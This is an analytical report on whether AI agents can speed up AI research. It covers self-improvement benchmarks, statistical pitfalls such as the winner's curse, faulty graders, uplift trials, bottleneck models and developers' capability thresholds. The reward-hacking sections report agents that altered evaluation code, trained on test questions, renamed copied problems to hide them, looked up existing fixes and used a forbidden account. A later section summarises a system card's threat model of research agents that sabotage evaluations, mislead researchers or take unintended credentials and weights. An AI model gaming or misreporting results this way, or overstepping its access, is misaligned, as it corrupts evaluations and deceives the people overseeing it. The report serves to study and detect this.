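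Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because an agent's own score rests on fewer tests than the pooled figure and the extra noise lowers its correlation. The correlations also give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the clade estimate's correlation drops to 0.51 on one benchmark, not far above the 0.41 and 0.44 for the older guides, but rises to 0.87 on the other.

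The better guide modestly improved the search's results. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 software tasks, the new method found one that solved 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, which is two tasks fewer, and used more than twice the processor time.

CMP describes how good a lineage becomes, so it still doesn't measure r. A lineage can do well because it started from a good program, even if its members are mediocre improvers. CMP also depends on how an agent's descendants perform, so a benchmark that stops after one round can estimate it only from the agent's own score.

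### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

An agent that improves only on the tasks it practised will be little help in a later round of AI research. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far gains carry over between six games that mainly require planning, reasoning or exploration. It tests three methods of self-improvement. ACE keeps a growing book of advice, AHE rewrites the harness, and HyperAgents (Zhang and colleagues) can edit its whole program. Agents practised on one game at a time with each method, giving 18 combinations of method and game.

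| Level | What the improved agent faces | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Tasks it has already practised | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks in the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main skill (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues divide each gain by the distance between the initial score and a reference score. AHE raised its score on new tasks in the game Hero from 0.097 to 0.526, a gain of 47.5% of the distance to the reference score of 1. A result of 100% doesn't necessarily mean mastery, because on two of the games the published figures imply that the reference is HyperAgents' own final score.

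Transfer between games was uneven and depended on the direction. All three methods did better at the reasoning game Sweepmine after practising on Hero, another reasoning game, but did worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. Two of the six games had only five test tasks each, so some of these changes may be noise.

The agents also left their own improvement process unchanged, so their repeated improvement was not recursive. Xu and colleagues examined the 915 changes that the three methods had kept by the end. About 88% were to prompts and memory, and the rest were to the harness that carries out the task. None changed the improvement process, even though HyperAgents had permission to change it.

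A smaller experiment on the game Combat explicitly allowed a variant of HyperAgents to change its improver while it worked on an existing harness, DeepSeek Harness. The score rose from 0.751 to 1.326. With the improver held fixed, it rose to 1.207, a gain about four-fifths as large. Changing the improver may have helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on it.

### Changing the harness or the weights

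Of these experiments, only RSI-Env lets the agent change the model's weights; the others change only the harness. A harness loop is much cheaper, and it can raise scores substantially. On ALE-Bench, with the same $20 budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in AIDE²'s final harness, while the far stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. Part of that gap comes from a defect in the starting harness, where 48 runs stopped early because their prompts grew too long for the model to read.

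But a better harness mostly helps a model use the abilities it already has. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 scored about the same in both harnesses. Once the harness no longer limits the agent, a loop that can change only the harness will probably stop finding large gains. r will then fall until someone supplies a better model.

An agent that is allowed to train the model may not do so. RSI-Env offered training on 32 processors, and in 12 runs without benchmark feedback the agents could choose what to change. Only two of those runs ended with new weights. The other ten, including all eight with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra as the improver, changed only the harness. The two runs that changed weights used a model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download. The weights of the leading commercial models are private, so only their developers could run the same loop on them.

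## When is a higher score not a real improvement?

Every loop in the previous section used a score to decide which changes to keep. But a score can rise when nothing has improved. The new version may have been lucky, the agent may have found a way around the task or already had the answer, or the grader may have been wrong. These errors need different checks. Rerunning the test exposes a lucky score, but a model that has memorised the test will score just as well again.

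### Picking the luckiest run

Two training runs of the same program usually give different scores, because details such as the order of the examples depend on random numbers. If an agent tries ten changes that have no effect, it is effectively drawing ten scores from the same distribution. If those scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.54s above the mean, and the best of 20 would be about 1.87s above it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

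If a model averages 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 43.1% on average, and the best of 20 about 43.7%. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore honestly report a gain of three points or more for changes that did nothing.

If all the variation comes from the random seed, retraining the winner with fresh seeds brings its expected score back to 40%. But a change with no overall benefit can still happen to suit the questions on the test, and a re-run on the same questions keeps that advantage. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.6 points for luck with seeds and 1.2 points for luck with questions, which together make the spread of 2. About 2.0 points of the winner's 3.1-point lead then come from the seeds and 1.1 from the questions. Fresh seeds bring the expected score down to 41.1%, and a new held-out test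 is needed to remove the rest of the lead.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in real loops by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of selection questions. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 selection questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on those 600 questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

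Some of these loops also made real progress, especially when they began with a one-sentence instruction that was easy to improve. When Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a starting instruction that was already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the held-out scores changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. This matters for claims about self-improvement because the recipes behind the best models are already well tuned, which leaves fewer easy gains.

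Accepting a change only if the improvement is statistically significant can leave a model worse off than the simple rule of keeping whatever scores better. When Hu and Tang tried the stricter rule on a question-sorting task, the two models they tested ended up 7.4 and 12.3 points worse off. A small test can't establish most real improvements, so a strict rule rejects them along with the false ones. None of the rules they tried reliably beat the simple one over a whole run.

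Leaving the search unchanged and checking its result separately was more useful. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 fresh questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used with 16 selection questions. This check removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. These loops changed only instructions, so the figures may differ for agents that train models or write code.

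Once anyone uses the fresh questions to choose between versions, they are no longer fresh. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) therefore proposes that automated research use an easily computed score to steer the search and a protected test, whose results never feed back into the search, to confirm discoveries. PostTrainBench does not separate the two, since its agents may run the real test as often as they like while they work.

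Readers can correct for the winner's curse only if they know how many attempts there were. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that studies run by agents often rely on a single seed or give no estimate of variation, and that typical pipelines keep no record of discarded comparisons. In InnovationEval, for example, agents reran nearly identical training jobs and largely left this out of their write-ups. Wang and colleagues found that models that scored lower on their tasks were more likely to accept gains smaller than the standard error.

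### Reward hacking in PostTrainBench

The best-documented cases of reward hacking in this area come from PostTrainBench, where agents post-train a small model for one known test. In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a model its developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues then explicitly banned both and added an automatic judge. The judge, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each finished run and looks for test data or forbidden models.

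The agents generally understood the rules, and many wrote themselves reminders to keep test questions out of the training data. But when Rank and colleagues evaluated a further group of agents, they recorded 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, including 8 on the programming test HumanEval. Only 12 of the 84 runs were on HumanEval, so the judge may have flagged two-thirds of those. Flagged runs get only the untrained model's score, which would help explain why Opus 4.6 scored lower on HumanEval than untrained models that saw a few solved examples.

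Most often, the agents loaded the test questions and trained on them. In some runs they copied individual questions into data they had labelled as synthetic. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to notice. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also studied the evaluation and wrote training examples to match what it tested or rewarded. In one run, Kimi K2.5 gave up after several failed attempts, submitted the developer's finished model, and admitted this in a note in its code.

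Some of the contamination may have been accidental, though the scores are equally unreliable either way. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on test questions from the function-calling benchmark BFCL for three of the four base models, but the public copy of BFCL labels its test questions as training data. Opus 4.6 also used a public collection of programming examples that contained problems derived from HumanEval.

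Rank and colleagues count some rule violations as "reward hacking" even though they may not have made the score false. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI account provided for grading. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the agent. Using the account broke the rules, but the data could still have made the model it was training better at the task.

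They also note that the best agent was flagged most often, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general link is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags. The counts also depend on a judge that can wrongly flag agents or miss cheating, and it is most likely to miss the copying that agents hide best.

Comparing several benchmarks can expose a reward hack without anyone reading the code. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a training run in which a model's score on the software test SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump, so Poolside looked for a reward hack and found one.

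A hack does more damage during training than in a final test, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever earned the reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, trained models to do machine-learning engineering and saw this on difficult tasks, where some early models randomly shuffled the sample answer file supplied with a task and submitted it. The researchers then had another model inspect each program before it ran, and gave a negative reward to any program judged to be cheating.

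*BAITBENCH* (2026) directly measures agents' tendency to cheat. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and because the designers know where each shortcut is, they can detect its use more reliably than a judge searching for any possible trick. An agent that ignores the planted shortcuts could still exploit one the designers never thought of.

### Answers the agent already had

Models may look up published solutions to many benchmark tasks if nothing prevents it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the projects' version histories, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

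The 63% overstates how much Opus depended on these answers. That share accounts for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when Opus lost access to them. Unless the restrictions changed something else, Opus could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from using what it has memorized, and developers now also train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tried to control for this in their work on Frontis-MA1. They built 5,758 training tasks, many from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. Their main test, MLE-Bench Lite, consists of 22 past Kaggle competitions, so they excluded every MLE-Bench competition from the training tasks. They also excluded material related to MLE-Bench from a store of general advice used in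 an enhanced version of their harness.

In the standard harness, the original Qwen model reached medal standard in 39.4% of attempts and the trained model in 60.6%, averaged over three runs of each. The enhanced harness raised the trained model's rate to 71.2%. Choosing the best program on validation data did not inflate this result, since the validation figure was slightly lower, at 68.2%.

Yang and colleagues could not control what data Qwen had been trained on before they received it. Some of the competitions date from 2013, and people have discussed them publicly for years. Earlier exposure to this material should matter little when comparing the original and trained versions, because both share the same earlier training and used the same harness. It matters more for the claim that the trained model in its enhanced harness beats GPT-5.5 in Codex, since the two models may have memorized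 different amounts about the competitions.

Removing identical competitions still leaves thousands of similar ones, which the training was meant to give the model practice on. The resulting gain is real for competitions of this kind, but it may not extend to other research. Yang and colleagues checked this on ten tasks from NatureBench, where agents try to match results from published scientific papers, with the answers hidden and web search disabled. The trained model matched the published result on seven tasks, and the original model did so on five. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that the skill carries over.

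### Noisy and faulty graders

When an AI model grades open-ended answers, it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Averaging several independent gradings divides this random error by the square root of the number of gradings. If a single grade has a standard deviation of three points, the average of nine has a standard deviation of one point. Averaging does not reduce bias, such as a tendency to give long answers higher marks, because the bias affects every grading in the same way.

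Evaluators can find out how much of an apparent gain is noise by resubmitting the original model or program as if it were a new entry. Since nothing has changed, any gain is an error. After several such submissions, they know how large a gain can appear without any real improvement. These unchanged controls also help when a company updates the grading model, because the control's score will usually shift too.

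*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that first runs an unchanged program with several random seeds to measure the noise. It later re-runs the best candidates with new seeds and accepts only improvements that exceed the noise by a set margin. Before accepting a new task, Wang and colleagues similarly test whether the differences between solutions are larger than the variation from repeated evaluation.

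None of this will reveal a grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because the sample consisted of hard problems, but the faulty problems in the sample alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

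A test that rejects correct solutions lowers scores at first. It can later produce a false gain if a new model was trained on the original solution and reproduces a detail that the test requires but the task description omits. Further gains near the top of such a benchmark may therefore come mostly from contamination.

Graders can also give scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues found that 37% of the repairs they made while building their tasks concerned ways to raise the score without doing the intended work. Human experts who reviewed the finished tasks were less confident than AI judges that the tasks would resist shortcuts, which is a reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone for this check.

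### What the defences can do, and what they cost

Re-running the scoring in a sealed environment, as in the Vals tasks, keeps an agent from raising its score by tampering with the scoring code, and repeated runs show whether a result was luck. But if the agent submits finished weights that it trained on the test questions, they will score just as well in the sealed environment. To detect this, evaluators have to retrain the model from the agent's code and inspect the training data, or test the submitted weights on new questions.

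Confirming a small gain by retraining is expensive. With the two-point spread from the earlier example, a real gain of one point reaches two standard errors only after 32 runs each of the old and new versions. PostTrainBench estimates that ten hours on one processor costs up to $30, so those 64 runs could cost $1,920 for a single base model and test. A full-scale pre-training run costs too much to repeat that often, so evidence about small gains in pre-training has to come from smaller models.

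New tasks are the best defence against memorised answers, but they are expensive to make. Wang and colleagues used only papers from 2026, and each accepted task in their main set took a median of 170 million tokens to build, although most of those tokens came from re-reading stored text, which costs less. Human checking adds to the cost. OpenAI's audit involved at least six reviews for each of 138 problems, or at least 828 in total. Scores on new tasks can't be compared with earlier scores until someone runs the older models on the new tasks. The tasks also don't stay new for long. On SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark that OpenAI has audited for faults, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

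Published logs would let outsiders count the discarded attempts and search for looked-up answers. After agents had found solutions online to tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, its team announced that an AI judge would examine every successful attempt. Submitters may challenge the judge's findings, and the team plans to release the judge so that submitters can check their entries first. The release would help honest submitters catch mistakes, but it would also let others adjust an entry until the judge accepts it.

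Full logs contain working solutions, so publishing them lets future agents find or remember the answers. Designers can hold back a task's logs until they retire it, but then outsiders cannot check the scores while people still rely on them.

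## Does a high score mean that AI progress will speed up?

A score can pass every check in the previous section and still be weak evidence that AI will improve faster. For it to be strong evidence, the task also has to resemble the research that AI companies do, and the result has to hold for models of commercial size. The work that agents have sped up must have been limiting the pace of research, and people have to use what the agents produce.

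### Where the chain can break

Companies' real research can be much harder for agents than a benchmark suggests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability tests may not reflect how much research companies actually automate, and propose tracking how researchers divide their time. The futurist Ramez Naam points to OpenAI's records of its own research, where its models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was estimated to be 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on coding tasks that take people three hours. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ and a researcher may step in before an agent has failed, but these differences probably don't explain all of the twelvefold gap in task length.

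A result can also fail to carry over to larger models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Other improvements may be greater in larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better pre-training algorithms have raised efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. A benchmark that uses small models could therefore miss some of the most valuable improvements.

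People may also be unable to use everything that agents produce. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Even the output people use may not speed up progress, because improvements tend to get harder to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

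### The bottleneck formula

A rule from computing called Amdahl's law puts a number on the effect of a bottleneck. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. Suppose a project takes 16 days and half of that is coding, so p = 0.5. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes one day instead of eight, the rest of the work still takes eight days, and the project takes nine. That is a speed-up of 16/9, or about 1.78. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take eight days, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.

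Making agents even faster at work they already do well soon adds little to the overall speedup. If agents speed up half of the work (p = 0.5), raising k from 8 to 100 increases the overall speedup only from 1.78 to 1.98. Extending the original eightfold gain to 90% of the work would raise it to 4.7. A benchmark result showing that agents can do a new kind of task is therefore more useful for forecasting than another record score on a familiar one.

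### Eight times as much code

The evidence of acceleration that people quote most often comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

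Anthropic's 8 is the increase in how much code people produce, while k is how much faster they code per hour spent coding, so putting 8 into the formula as k would wrongly imply that research goes 1.78 times as fast. The formula assumes that each piece of research needs the same amount of code as before, so code output can grow only as fast as research does. If coding used to take half the time, code output could at most double. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that non-coding work cannot be such a strict bottleneck at Anthropic. The alternative is that much of the extra code does little for research.

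Kwa's main analysis assumes that the code is as useful as before and that extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. In the simplest version, a researcher's total output is multiplied by M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code grows and β is the share of time that coding used to take. If M = 8 and β = 0.5, total output is 2.83 times as high. Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

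| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people move their time to that work and must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code, whereas if it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up. The close offset is partly a coincidence, because the effects cancel best when M, the increase in useful code, is near 7.4. If the real increase were fourfold, raising the elasticity by one would lower the uplift by about a tenth.

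The real increase may well be smaller than eightfold. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 if Anthropic's code is similarly padded and AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa doubts that padding has been this large and settles on about 2.5, which excludes any help with tasks other than coding. If AI also made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

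Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One objection is that the discounts multiply. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, the real increase is about 2.7 times, and its square root is only 1.6. Another is that much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which can be good for business without advancing research. Kwa's models also assume that people divide their time to help research most, but they may write more code because it has become easy and enjoyable. Anthropic could settle part of this by measuring how staff spend their time and having reviewers check samples of the code for padding.

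The pace of AI progress depends on computing power as well as researcher uplift. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which estimates the speed-up in progress as researcher uplift to the power 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace.

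### What trials of uplift have found

The direct way to measure uplift is to choose at random which tasks people may use AI on. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and, as Fortune reports, 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it and afterwards still believed that it had made them 20% faster. Most of them used an editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. Their misjudgment is still relevant because many later estimates of uplift rely on people's impressions.

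METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse, and developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably report how long each task took. METR therefore treats the results as very weak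 evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

Estimates from 2026 of how much time AI saves come from methods without random assignment. In one, METR (2026) had a language model judge how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. For seven of METR's technical staff, the estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The staff had chosen which tasks to give to an agent, so the figures can't be applied to the rest of their work.

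METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that a project doesn't really need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

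*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, offers the closest parallel to Anthropic's figure. It estimates that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports 741% more lines of code (about 8.4 times as many) but only 20% more releases.

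Counting releases may understate the gain, since a project that publishes monthly updates may put more into each one. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and matching them with similar developers can't fully correct for that. Even so, an eightfold increase in lines of code is compatible with a small increase in finished software.

### The case that self-improving AI is near

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the benchmark trends point to self-improving AI soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. Clark expects a demonstration of this within a year or two, with a model weaker than the leading ones.

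Clark's argument depends on many different measures having risen together. The best score on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The best score on MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions, rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. The length of task that models succeed at half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark acknowledges that each measure has flaws, but unrelated flaws would be unlikely to produce the same trend in all of them. Much of a researcher's day goes to tasks such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which often take a person a few hours and so already fall within the 12-hour range.

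Clark also argues that AI research needs little genius. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Clark calls "meat and potatoes" engineering. If so, an AI that never had an original idea could still advance the field, though more slowly. Anthropic adds that if people only have to choose research directions, each can steer far more work than before.

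Models' judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session in an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are apparently becoming useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but that is some way from making better choices overall.

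*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that if AI took over all of the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This assumes that returns to research hold up and no other bottleneck appears.

### The case that judgement is the bottleneck

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same scores. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the benchmarks cover narrow tasks with easily verified results, while research often requires people to judge whether an idea deserves more time without a score to guide them. Agents did badly at this in the shadow evaluations. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress where results are easy to check, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but they don't think it will lead to general self-improvement.

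This is a serious problem for Clark's argument because nearly all the benchmarks have a reliable way to score the result, even if their individual flaws are unrelated. Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on, so scores would rise together whether or not agents were getting better at the rest of research. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't resolve this. In May, Clark had only modest results to point to. By September, Naam could cite an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof is strong evidence that AI can be inventive, but proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to verify.

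Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about bottlenecks that nobody notices until they slow progress. For example, companies did not realise how important energy supply would be until they began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If new kinds of work keep appearing, nobody can calculate the eventual speed-up by listing today's tasks and counting how many an agent can do.

The weak point in their case, as they acknowledge, is that nobody knows how much the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. Clark's argument implies that most of this progress does not depend on it.

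### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues describe an outcome between these two. AI might rapidly improve at optimising algorithms, and so speed up that part of its own development, without improving as quickly at work in the wider economy. The acceleration could also be a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model requires two procedures and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost cannot fall below the cost of the other.

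They also estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, they find that each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They assume that a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough to raise the index by roughly another point. From the uplift that engineers report, they estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared. Each point would then lead to only about 0.6 of a further point, and the gains would shrink with each cycle.

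On these numbers, the feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been strengthening. Naam estimates it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong. The estimates differ this much mostly because people outside the companies know so little about the inputs. For instance, there are no public figures on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI agents. The 9% also depends on self-reported uplift, which METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust.

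### Observations that could separate the two views

In January 2026 Toner and colleagues listed indicators that could show which way AI research is heading. They describe two ways people could remain essential. In the Amdahl's law model, some tasks resist automation and limit the overall pace. In the "expanding pie" model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new work that only people can do. For some of their indicators, the table shows what we would expect if Clark is right, what we would expect if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and what has happened since.

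| Indicator | If self-improving AI is near | If judgement is the bottleneck | Observed since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Keeps rising | Keeps rising on tasks that are easy to check | METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of its tests |
| Success on "messy" tasks with no clear measure | Follows the benchmarks upward | Lags well behind | Agents' papers failed in both shadow evaluations, but there is no trend yet |
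| Size of the tasks people delegate | AI completes whole projects alone | AI helps with nearly everything but people direct it | Claude collaborates on or leads over 90% of Anthropic's research tasks and completes none autonomously |
| Work left for people | Shrinks | Shifts to new tasks that AI can't do | Code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now does part of it |
| Spending on AI agents | Rises steeply | Rises, then levels off | OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of research computing that goes to coding agents |

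The growth in task length is little help in deciding between the two views, because both predict it. The spending figure is hard to interpret without knowing OpenAI's starting share, since a share that rose 100-fold from almost nothing could still be small. The history of code review at Anthropic fits either view so far. Review did become a new bottleneck for people, as the expanding pie model predicts, but AI began to take over that work within months.

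Toner and colleagues also recommended measuring the pace of progress and the gap between companies' internal and public models. METR has since examined both at Anthropic. It estimates that the models' benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration is clear only if unreleased models are counted. METR's finding is the strongest evidence so far for Clark's view. But the scores come from tasks that are easy to verify, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out, and Kapoor and Narayanan too expect rapid gains on such tasks.

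A better test would track agents' performance on the messy tasks over time. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly with newer models. If the original researchers start accepting agents' papers within a year or two, it will be hard to argue that judgement is a lasting bottleneck. Continued rejections would be harder to interpret, unless the companies' overall progress also slowed while their agents kept improving at every scored task.

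## What do AI developers measure internally, and what do they publish?

Outsiders can test a released model, but only its developer can observe how much it speeds up the company's own research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a practical reason to measure this, because their safety policies all include capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability at which stronger precautions apply.

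The dangers these thresholds address arise mostly inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of two models released in November, analyzes how a research agent could do harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the analysis. An agent might alter evaluation code, supply unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and any of these actions could look like ordinary work. If reviewers missed them, later models could have weaker safety measures. An agent might also obtain credentials or model weights that nobody meant it to have.

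### The thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds in the 2025 versions of the three policies.

| Developer and threshold | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with what researchers had in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
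| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Cause a "dramatic acceleration", with two years of progress in one at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have helped to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

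Companies revise these policies often. OpenAI was still using its 2025 version in June 2026, when METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but Zvi's coverage of METR's work there shows that "dramatic acceleration" was still one of the company's thresholds in November.

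A company can look for signs of OpenAI's High threshold as soon as it has a model, by testing the model and asking researchers how much it helps. A threshold defined by the pace of progress is harder to apply, because showing that progress has sped up takes months of data, and the models responsible are already in use during those months. A threshold for full automation can miss speedups that come earlier. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

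OpenAI's 2025 policy requires stronger security for a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI runs most of the tests itself and decides what the results mean, so whether it must halt depends largely on its own judgment.

### The five tests of GPT-6.2

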